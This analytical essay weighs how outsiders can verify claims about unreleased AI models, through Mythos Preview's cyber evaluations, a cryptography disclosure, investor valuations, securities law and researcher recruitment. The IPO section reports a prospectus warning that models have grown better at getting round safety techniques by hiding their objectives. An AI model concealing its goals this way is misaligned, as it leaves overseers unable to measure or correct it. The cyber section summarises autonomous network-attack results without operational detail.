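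The construction uses a set of shifts, each exactly one unit long. Any two points that differ by one of these shifts form a unit pair, so more shifts give more pairs. Erdős's grid gets its shifts from ordinary whole-number coordinates. The model took its shifts from a sequence of ever larger number systems, in which the number of shifts grows fast enough to give more unit pairs than the grid. It then projected the points onto the plane.

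Nine outside mathematicians went through the model's argument and clearly understood it, since they could simplify it and strengthen its conclusion. Their paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), gives a complete proof that is shorter and somewhat more general than the model's. One of the nine, Will Sawin, noticed that a single prime number could replace the many that the model had used. The simplest form of their proof gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture, and Sawin has since raised it to 0.014.

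OpenAI had asked for the companion paper, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. It matters little here that the company picked its reviewers, because the proof was public and any other mathematician could look for a mistake. In a private product trial, it would be a reason for caution. Computers have also checked the proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version in 14,831 lines of Lean and mentions a separate version of about 33,000 lines. Both assume the same two older theorems.

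Even a computer check needs some human judgement. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement somebody typed in, which may differ subtly from the famous problem. Experts therefore often still have to read the theorem statement, as the cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). This is fairly easy for the unit distance problem because it can be stated in one sentence.

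Readers can't tell from a correct proof whether a model found it in one attempt with little compute or, as with the Navier–Stokes proof, with thousands of agents. They have to rely on what they are told. Alon and colleagues, for example, report that the model generated the mathematics in one go and that people then improved the presentation with the help of Codex.

It is just as hard for outsiders to judge how reliable the model is. OpenAI found the result by running the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, but didn't state how many there were. A model with a 1% chance of solving each problem has a 63% chance of solving at least one out of a hundred. OpenAI later measured how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computing. That helps, but OpenAI picked the problem because a model had already solved it, so the success rate on the others could be far lower.

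A single proof also shows little about how well a model does other kinds of work. OpenAI stressed that it built the model for general reasoning and not specially for mathematics. But mathematical problems can be stated exactly and their answers checked, which isn't true of most paid work. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, told Scientific American that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new, but had applied known tools extremely well. The proof was excellent evidence for a rival deciding whether OpenAI had become much better at mathematics, but a bank choosing software to handle customer complaints could learn very little from it.

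### Did Mythos Preview live up to its billing?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a leap in finding software flaws and in writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of those flaws. Tests by outsiders with access support the claim much more strongly for writing exploits than for finding flaws.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks that no model could do before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and which AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation,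 of a network with industrial equipment. AISI couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos under the same name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed the company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Whether GPT-5.5 appeared level with Mythos or clearly behind it therefore depended on which version of Mythos was used in the comparison.

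Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that this mix-up explained part of the public argument. It combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index. The index put the newer Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Scores were already near the maximum on several of the tests first used to compare the two models, which hid the difference between them. Some of the index's inputs came from the developers themselves, but the independent results pointed the same way.

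The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed, because it comes from real software that different people searched with different amounts of effort. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes Mozilla, the browser's maker, as saying that an early Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, while work with Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22. Epoch AI found that reports of serious flaws across 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget.

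A much less flattering result came from curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, never got direct access to the model, but someone with access scanned curl's code for him. According to his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours his team accepted one, of low severity, while three were false alarms and the fifth was an ordinary bug. He concluded that the excitement had been mainly marketing. He also praised the roughly 20 other bugs in the report, which included hardly any false alarms, and pointed out that other AI tools had already prompted two or three hundred fixes. Few flaws may have been left for any model to find, so curl is a harsh test of the claim.

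Stanislav Fort's company AISLE, which sells a competing service, tested eight smaller models on the flaw Anthropic had showcased. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight spotted it, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. But AISLE had isolated the faulty code for them and explained its context. The essay *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that such help removes much of the difficulty, because in practice somebody must first find the right few lines in an enormous program. Fort also says that the test didn't cover discovery from start to finish.

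A follow-up test, prompted by a critic, weakened AISLE's case more. Fort's team gave six of the models both the faulty code and the repaired version, three times each. All six flagged the faulty code every time, but three also flagged the repaired code every time, and only one was right on every run. By Bayes' rule, an alarm that is equally likely with and without a flaw is no evidence of one. Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms is therefore more valuable than a count of flaws suggests. Epoch AI sees the model's advantage in discovery mostly in that low rate and in judging which flaws are serious.

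### Confirmation without the method

In July 2026 Anthropic used Mythos Preview to attack cryptography and published the results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a faster attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected systems in use. Green explains that the HAWK attack is very easy to verify, since it runs in a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme and anyone with the code can watch it recover the keys. The AES result is harder to verify because nobody could ever finish running the attack, so the modest speed-up has to be checked on paper.

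In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026, the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They had told the US government first, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. On its own, the statement would give outsiders little reason to believe it, since none of them could have shown it to be false.

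Actions by governments and by the two companies themselves make the claim far more believable. Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency has no shares to sell, and vouching for a baseless claim would damage its reputation. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. Both companies also brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027, which would be an expensive step for a firm that had found nothing.

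The confirmation covers the discovery but includes almost nothing about the models that made it. Outsiders don't know how much of the work the models did, what it cost, or how many other algorithms the models attacked without success. A company that could break a cipher in practice could prove it without revealing its method by decrypting messages that strangers had sent it. It can't do this if the new attacks are still too slow to carry out, as the reassurance about immediate threats suggests. In that case the public has to rely on the few people who have seen the mathematics.

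## Do investors pay for models that customers cannot buy?

Investors have paid high prices for shares in developers whose best models weren't on sale, and even in companies with no model at all. But it is much harder to show that announcing an unreleased model raised the price. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic raised $65 billion while still withholding the model from ordinary customers.

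### Mythos, from internal use to release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos widely on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's technical report, *System Card* (2026), describes a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour beforehand, in case the model damaged the company's own systems. Anthropic had never held such a review before using a model internally.

The public learned of the model by accident a month later. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them. A draft blog post among them described Mythos as the company's most powerful model by far, but expensive to run and not ready for general release. A spokesperson then confirmed that a few customers were testing it. Another file described a retreat at an English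 manor house where the heads of European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities. Anthropic was evidently using unreleased work to court large customers before announcing it.

Anthropic officially announced Mythos on 7 April and limited it to about 40 organisations doing defensive security work, under a programme named Project Glasswing. According to the system card, Anthropic's safety policy didn't require it to hold the model back, so its managers were free to release it more widely.

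On 28 May Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* that the company promised the same day to bring Mythos-class models to all customers "in the coming weeks". Four days later it confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a stock market listing, and on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards. According to the company's early figures, at least 95% of Fable sessions ran entirely on the new model, with no requests passed to the weaker one.

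### Sales grew as fast as the valuation

Anthropic's valuation rose about two and a half times between February and late May. Its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose by nearly the same proportion.

| Date | Run-rate revenue | Latest valuation | Status of Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $10 billion | $183 billion | Unannounced |
| End of February 2026 | About $19 billion | $380 billion | In use by staff |
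| Early April | $30 billion | $380 billion | Announced, with gated access |
| Late May | $47 billion | $965 billion | Release promised within weeks |

The valuation in the top row comes from Fortune (2026). The February revenue is an inference from Nolan's calculation that the April figure implied 58% growth in March alone, which puts the run rate at about $19 billion at the start of March.

In May, investors paid about $20.50 for each dollar of yearly sales, calculated by dividing the valuation by the run rate. In February they paid between $20 and $38, depending on how far sales had risen when they agreed the price. The price per dollar of sales therefore didn't rise after Mythos became public, and it probably fell. OpenAI's investors paid about $34 in March, though the two companies calculate their run rates differently.

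Sales of other products can explain most of the rise in valuation. The 58% jump in March came almost entirely before anyone outside had heard of Mythos, and ordinary customers couldn't buy a model of that class until June. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said the new money would help the company serve "historic demand", which had strained its computers at busy hours. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysts' note for investors, argued that the company's protection against competitors came from an existing product, Claude Code, a programming tool with 54% of the enterprise market. Customers build it into their own systems and find it hard to replace. The note put the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at only 6 to 12 months.

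Mythos may still have added to Anthropic's valuation. Investors usually pay less per dollar of sales as a company gets bigger, and Mythos may have kept Anthropic's price relative to sales from falling further. The publicity may also have increased sales of older models, if security chiefs who admired Glasswing then chose Claude for other work. Some investors may have known about Mythos before the leak, in which case even the February price could have included it. Separating the two causes would require a similar company without a model like Mythos, or a market price for Anthropic from just before and just after the announcement, and neither existed in April.

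When investors paid in May, Anthropic had already promised to release the model within weeks. Those investors might have paid much less for a model that customers would never get.

The release didn't bring a new surge in sales either. Revenue rose 144% in the second quarter, when Fable 5 had been out for only three weeks, and 47% in the third, to $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Mowshowitz mentions problems with how Fable retains customers' data, dislike of several Opus models and strong competition from Astra. Growth might have been even slower without Fable 5, but investors who had expected the release to speed it up would have been disappointed.

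### What a daily share price can show

Google's parent company, Alphabet, was already publicly traded when Google announced its first chatbots, so its share price gives a more direct test. In February 2023 Google introduced Bard, which only selected testers could use. Reuters noticed that an advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day, a loss of about $100 billion. In December 2023, the day after Google announced Gemini, whose Ultra version was not yet on sale, the shares rose 5.3%, while the Nasdaq Composite rose about 1.4%.

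Investors clearly react to news about models they can't use, but it is less clear how much of each share price movement came from the unreleased model. When Alphabet's shares fell after Bard's mistake, Microsoft had shown its own AI search engine the day before. Google put a smaller Gemini model into Bard on the same day it announced the Gemini family. Alphabet also earns most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, so its shareholders may have cared less about selling Gemini than about whether a competitor's chatbot would take people away from Google's search engine.

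### Billions for companies with nothing to announce

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised billions of dollars without a product or a public claim about what its models could do. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024 and planned to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, without selling anything along the way. In September 2024, Reuters reported that the company had ten employees and had raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation. By April 2025, according to the Financial Times, it had raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation.

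According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, SSI has released no models, papers or products, and a launch rumoured for August 2026 never happened. SSI's valuation therefore rose more than sixfold in seven months without a benchmark preview, a demonstration or a solved problem. The company may have shown investors results in private, but it made no public announcements about its models' abilities that could have persuaded them. The case is evidence of investors' faith in Sutskever and doesn't prove that announcing a model brings in money.

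David Silver, who led work on reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in late 2025. FutureSearch reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion, also with no models, papers or products. Both Silver and Sutskever already had famous results. Silver had led the team that built AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and Sutskever had helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the boom in neural networks in 2012. Such a record works as a costly signal in Spence's sense because a weaker researcher could not easily have acquired it, and both founders had already done the work it required.

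Developers with this kind of reputation seem able to raise billions, while those with large sales raise tens of billions at a time. SSI's $3 billion would have covered about four weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the gap in research was smaller than such totals suggest, because other companies spend much of their computing on serving customers. Having no product is a real advantage in this respect, but only as long as investors keep funding the research.

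Releasing no models also protects a young company such as SSI from comparison with its rivals. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in 2025 before it had a product, and has since released two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. FutureSearch scores them 25 and 26 on an index where the top five models score between 54 and 58.

### Is an unreleased model like a financial option?

A call option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. Stewart Myers, in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1977), applied the idea to companies, whose value lies partly in investments they could make later. An unreleased model looks like such an option, because the developer can pay the cost of release whenever it likes and start earning revenue from it. Until then, the argument goes, the model supports the company's valuation and costs nothing to serve.

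A model can be worth more unreleased because the company can still avoid a bad launch. Suppose releasing Halden's H4 costs 8, and sales are equally likely to be worth 16 if demand is strong or 4 if it is weak. Halden will know which in six months. If it releases now, it can expect sales of 10 and a gain of 2. If it waits, it gains 8 when demand is strong and keeps the model back when demand is weak, for an average gain of 4. H4 is therefore worth twice as much unreleased.

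The example assumes that H4 is as valuable in six months as it is today. If competitors' progress takes a quarter of its value in the meantime, strong demand is worth only 12, and waiting brings an average gain of 2, the same as releasing now. PitchBook's half-life of 6 to 12 months would mean a loss of between 29% and 50%. Waiting would then be worth 1.7 at most, and Halden should release. (A lead on benchmarks needn't fade at the same speed as the sales it could bring, so this is only a rough guide.)

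Halden's decision to hold back H4 has a close parallel in option theory. *Theory of Rational Option Pricing* (Robert Merton, 1973) showed that the owner of a call option on a share that pays no dividends never gains by exercising it early. Dividends can change this, because the owner misses them while waiting. Halden likewise misses sales while it holds back H4, and its loss grows with the amount customers would pay for the model this month.

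Withholding a model also costs money. Anthropic offered Glasswing's members up to $100 million in credits, or about $2.5 million for each organisation. It also had to test the model and run it for its own staff. Some of the chips would have cost the same whether or not Anthropic released the model. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company's contracts can oblige it to pay for years for computing it doesn't use, and that customers who pay by usage, often without a long-term commitment, supplied 80% of first-half revenue. A developer with idle chips therefore saves little by withholding a model.

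Withholding a model saves much more when chips are short. Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $5.0 billion for computing on short-term contracts, which were priced well above its long-term ones. Serving an expensive new model to everyone would probably have meant renting more computing at those prices or slowing down existing products. The argument is strongest during a shortage like this, and Anthropic was in roughly that situation in the spring of 2026.

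Unlike the owner of a financial option, a developer also can't be sure of being able to use its option to release a model, because its safeguards may not work, officials may object or it may not get enough chips. Anthropic has told investors that cloud providers have sometimes refused to supply as much computing as it wanted. In April it didn't consider any existing safeguards good enough to release Mythos, and in November it paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Investors should value the option less if they think the developer may be unable to release the model when they want the sales.

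Using H4 internally makes waiting more attractive, because Halden benefits from it every month without selling it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core plan as using AI to improve AI, and says the company argues that it would lose to competitors if this failed. An investor who believed in the plan could pay for a model that customers would never use. But any successor that H4 helped to build would eventually need customers too, because Halden needs revenue to pay for its chips. An option is worth nothing if nobody ever expects to use it, so a valuation based on H4 depends on Halden eventually releasing H4 or something built with it.

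### What does a stock market listing change?

Anthropic set the price of its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day, and the sale of 1.127 billion shares was completed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Existing holders sold about 24 million of these. The rest raised $91.6 billion for the company before fees, about a tenth of the $895.4 billion it has committed to spend, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure.

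To sell the shares, Anthropic had to publish a prospectus about its business, including models that it hadn't yet built. The prospectus warns that its current models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Nolan reports that Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure how well they follow its intentions. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reports an estimate that customers who broke the company's rules supplied 5% to 7% of revenue over nine months.

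The passages about future models are more ambitious. Anthropic wants Claude to work for weeks at a time on loosely defined jobs, with millions of copies running at once, which it calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". In an amendment of 2 November, it said its estimates and its expectations for future models suggested it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Eight days later, in another amended filing, it told investors it had met the definition. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, which nobody outside the company could test.

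Anthropic was more careful about money. It told investors not to expect comparable growth and gave no assurance of any growth, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words of risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus, against 15,600 in Meta's. Critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its models by calling them dangerous, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). A prospectus is weak evidence for that charge, because lawyers want it to include every serious risk, whether or not the warning makes the product look good.

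### What securities law punishes

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) doesn't vouch for any of this. Anthropic had to print on the cover that no regulator had judged whether the prospectus was accurate. The law relies instead on the threat of lawsuits and penalties.

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a false statement of an important fact when it took effect, or left out a fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. Anthropic's statement took effect on 18 November, the day after the company filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Buyers don't have to show that the company knew of the error. Directors and banks can defend themselves by proving that they investigated carefully, but the company has almost no such defence. In theory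 it could owe buyers as much as the $93.5 billion they paid, though it can reduce this by showing that the shares fell for other reasons.

Blog posts and interviews fall under a different rule, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which bans fraud in connection with buying or selling any security. It covers private sales too, so investors in the $65 billion round already had this protection. To win a lawsuit, they would have to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement, that they relied on it and that it caused their loss.

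The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives a listed company a defence against private lawsuits over a forecast that turns out wrong, provided the company labelled it as a forecast and added meaningful warnings. The defence doesn't cover statements made in an initial public offering, so it doesn't protect Anthropic's claims about future models in its prospectus, though it could protect similar claims on a later call with investors. Judges may still take specific warnings in a prospectus into account. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false just because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undermine its basis.

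Suppose Halden is listed on the stock market and is training a new model, H5. If its chief executive predicts that H5 will do most bookkeeping within a year, and gives proper warnings, the forecast is fairly safe legally. If the chief executive claims that H5 scored 90% on a test last week and this is false, Halden gets no special protection, because the claim is about the past. If the chief executive says only that H5 is "a step change", judges will probably treat it as sales talk too vague for an investor to rely on. The law thus makes precise claims riskier to fake but adds almost no risk to vague boasts, so investors have good reason to give more weight to a listed company's exact test scores.

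The threat works only if somebody can discover the lie. Suppose a false score would add 10 to the value of Tarn, Halden's weaker competitor, and would cost Tarn 30 if exposed. With a 50% chance of exposure, lying costs Tarn 5 on average. If Tarn never releases the model and the chance is only 10%, lying gains it 7 on average. In most private securities cases, investors can't demand a company's internal records until a judge lets the case proceed, and in a fraud case they must first set out detailed facts. With an unreleased model, those facts would usually have to come from a leak or an employee.

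Regulators have punished exaggerated claims about technology that customers couldn't yet buy. In 2018 Nikola, a company developing electric trucks, released a video of a truck that seemed to be driving but was rolling down a slope. It went public in 2020 and agreed the next year to pay $125 million to settle SEC charges over misleading statements about its products and prospects. A jury convicted its founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud in 2022, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025. In January 2025 the SEC also found that Presto Automation had misled investors about an AI product already in use, a system that took drive-through restaurant orders but needed human help with most of them.

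### Quiet periods, private showings and share sales

The law restricts what a company can tell investors while it prepares to sell shares. When Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft on 1 June, it cited Rule 135, which allows a bare notice of a planned offering, and gave neither a price nor a number of shares. Rule 169 lets a company at this stage keep giving customers the kind of factual product information it normally publishes, but doesn't cover forecasts. Anthropic could therefore launch Fable 5 eight days later, but publicly promoting its next model to investors would have been much riskier.

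While Halden is private, it can show H4 to a few funds and ask them for money. This becomes harder once Halden is listed on the stock market, because the SEC's Regulation FD bars it from giving important news to selected shareholders or analysts before everyone else, unless they agree to keep it confidential. Halden can still show H4 to customers.

Shareholders who want a model released can also push the share price down by selling on any trading day. In Anthropic's case, though, they have little power to demand a release, because the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a single special share, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board.

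A listed company generally has no duty to reveal an unreleased model just because investors would like to know about it, but its staff may not trade on important information that the public lacks. If H5 has just solved a famous problem and Halden keeps quiet, employees who know may have to postpone selling shares, unless they arranged the sales before they found out. Employees who receive much of their pay in shares therefore have a reason to want an announcement even when nobody plans a release.

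## Do unreleased models help to recruit and keep researchers?

Researchers can benefit from an unreleased model sooner than investors can, because staff use it at work long before customers pay for it. An unreleased model might therefore help a developer hire. But no known study isolates the effect of announcements on hiring, and pay, shares and fast growth explain the available figures at least as well.

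### What do researchers want from an employer?

A researcher choosing between Halden and Tarn may care about five things, and H4 supplies them in different ways.

| What the researcher wants | What announcing H4 adds | What internal access alone gives | What release changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and shares | May raise the share price | Nothing directly | Brings in the sales that both depend on |
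| Computing power | May attract money for chips | Nothing directly | Earns money for chips but uses many of them |
| The strongest model | Tells candidates that it exists | Supplies it in full | Ends the staff's exclusive access |
| Public credit | Supplies it to the people it names | None outside the company | Lets strangers confirm the work |
| A say in how the work is used | Lets outsiders join the argument | Only what managers allow | Makes the decision hard to reverse |

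Someone who mainly wants to work with the strongest model needs only internal access. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff use heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company has no plans to release. Anyone who wants to use Model 2 has to work at Anthropic, and that reason to join would disappear if customers could buy it. Anthropic could tell a candidate about such a model in confidence, so a public announcement mainly helps to attract people who haven't applied.

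Public credit doesn't require a release either. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Alpöge is now publicly credited with the result, but a colleague who improved the model's training may get no public credit if the company keeps the method secret.

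Developers can advertise computing power without mentioning a model. In January 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would have 350,000 advanced Nvidia chips. According to Fortune (2024), he gave the precise number to attract researchers. Withholding H4 would also leave a larger share of Halden's existing chips for its researchers.

### Do scientists accept lower pay for credit?

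Economists have tried to measure how much scientists in other fields value public credit. Scott Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, estimated how much salary biologists give up for permission to publish their research. He compared different job offers to the same person, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which would hide the trade-off in a comparison between people. In 1998 and 1999, he surveyed biologists with doctorates, most of them in temporary research posts, and kept the 66 who had at least two research offers, for a total of 166 offers.

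Permission to publish made almost no difference to salary when comparing different people. But among offers to the same person, those that allowed publishing paid about 24% less (a drop of 0.27 in the natural logarithm of salary). A biologist offered $80,000 by a firm that banned publishing could therefore expect about $61,000 from one that allowed it.

The estimate rests on little data. Stern had usable salary figures for 123 offers, and more than 90% of offers allowed publishing, so at most about a dozen banned it. When he left out academic jobs, the discount shrank and was only marginally significant.

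Scientists also differ in how much they care about publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would have given up publishing without extra pay, while some would hardly have done so for any amount of money. Candidates who thought themselves very able, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give it up. An earlier survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, which Sauermann and Roach describe in *The Price of Silence*, also found that more able scientists asked for more. So a secretive company can fill its posts, but it may have to pay extra for the best people.

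Stern's percentage doesn't carry over to AI developers. His biologists were weighing salaries of about $60,000, whereas a leading AI researcher may be comparing packages worth millions. Roach and Sauermann (2010) also found in *A taste for science?* that people who choose industry tend to care less about taking part in open science and more about salary and resources. And an announcement about an unreleased model, unlike a scientific paper, may not name the researchers or explain their method. But some strong AI researchers will probably still trade money for recognition, and they would value a signed paper about H4 more than a chart of its scores.

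By April 2025, Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo for some commercially sensitive papers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that analysts at Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, think the rules may have made the company less attractive to researchers. But 60% of the people who left in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which also keep the methods behind their best models largely secret, so freedom to publish is unlikely to have been the main attraction for most of them. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons, including cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public.

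### Who is winning researchers?

Anthropic leads on all the main measures of hiring and retention. The first column of figures below comes from the *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, and the other two come from Zeki's data on 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies.

| Developer | Employees still there after two years | Arrivals per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
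|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | No figure |

The ratio of arrivals to departures can be a misleading measure of retention because it depends heavily on growth. Suppose two companies each have 100 researchers and lose 10 in a year. If one doubles in size, it hires 110 people and has 11 arrivals per departure. If the other grows by 10%, it hires 20 and has 2 arrivals per departure, although it kept the same share of its staff. The ratio also depends on who is counted. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reports SignalFire's figure of two engineers joining Meta for each one who left, compared with Zeki's three.

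The retention figures for Anthropic cover people hired from 2021 to early 2023, according to *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025). The company released its first Claude model in March 2023, so most of them joined when it had nothing on sale. A young developer can evidently recruit well without a released model. It is less clear whether Anthropic could have kept these people without one, because during their second year many of them saw the company start selling Claude and their shares rise in value.

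Anthropic's lead also began before it announced Mythos in April 2026. Its ratio of 22 to 1 is from 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Mythos may have helped afterwards. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic in June 2026. Mythos was famous by then, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Within a day of Jumper's move, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI.

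Stern's method could help to separate these causes if someone surveyed researchers who held offers from several developers and recorded the pay, equity, computing power and access to unreleased models that came with each offer. A simpler test would compare Anthropic's offer acceptance rates before and after 7 April with a competitor's for the same periods. The companies presumably have these numbers, but none is known to have published them.

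### Can money replace a leading model?

Meta tested this in 2025. After Meta's Llama 4 model was poorly received, Zuckerberg set out to build a new research group by hiring from competitors. According to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI mainly to get its founder, Alexandr Wang, and some of his staff. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the typical offer to a researcher at $200 million over four years, about 100 times what their peers earned.

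Outsiders can't confirm such figures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of $100 million signing bonuses, but he had an interest in making Meta look desperate. Meta said press reports had misrepresented its packages. TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta's star AI recruit, is leaving* reports that Meta also called a reported $1.5 billion offer to Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, "inaccurate and ridiculous". Nobody has disclosed what Tulloch accepted.

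Meta assembled a team quickly by offering high pay. It had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers by the end of June 2025, most of them from OpenAI, though SemiAnalysis says that some leaders there turned down offers of a billion dollars. Fortune (2025) reported that one recruit went back to OpenAI in less than a month. A former insider quoted in *Zuckerberg's AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* said that some newcomers were frustrated at having to compete for computing power they had been promised. Meta replied that it believed its core group had more computing power per researcher than any other in the industry.

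The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Kan and colleagues found that it trailed two Chinese models, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. They were more impressed by how fast Meta was improving, but even on optimistic assumptions they didn't expect it to match OpenAI or Anthropic before the end of the year. Tulloch left in September, less than a year after joining. The Wall Street Journal reported that he was going to Anthropic, though neither company confirmed it.

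Meta's experience suggests that high pay can attract researchers to a company without a leading model, but may not keep them for long. The evidence is imperfect because Meta also offered recruits enormous computing power and the chance to rebuild a research group. OpenAI raised pay after losing staff, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to match Meta's offers in 2025 and said people were staying anyway, the news site OODA Loop reported. A year later, TNW reported that Anthropic was thought to pay more than any other AI developer, and that Amodei was said to worry about people joining for the money. Anthropic's recent success in hiring therefore can't be credited to its models or mission alone.

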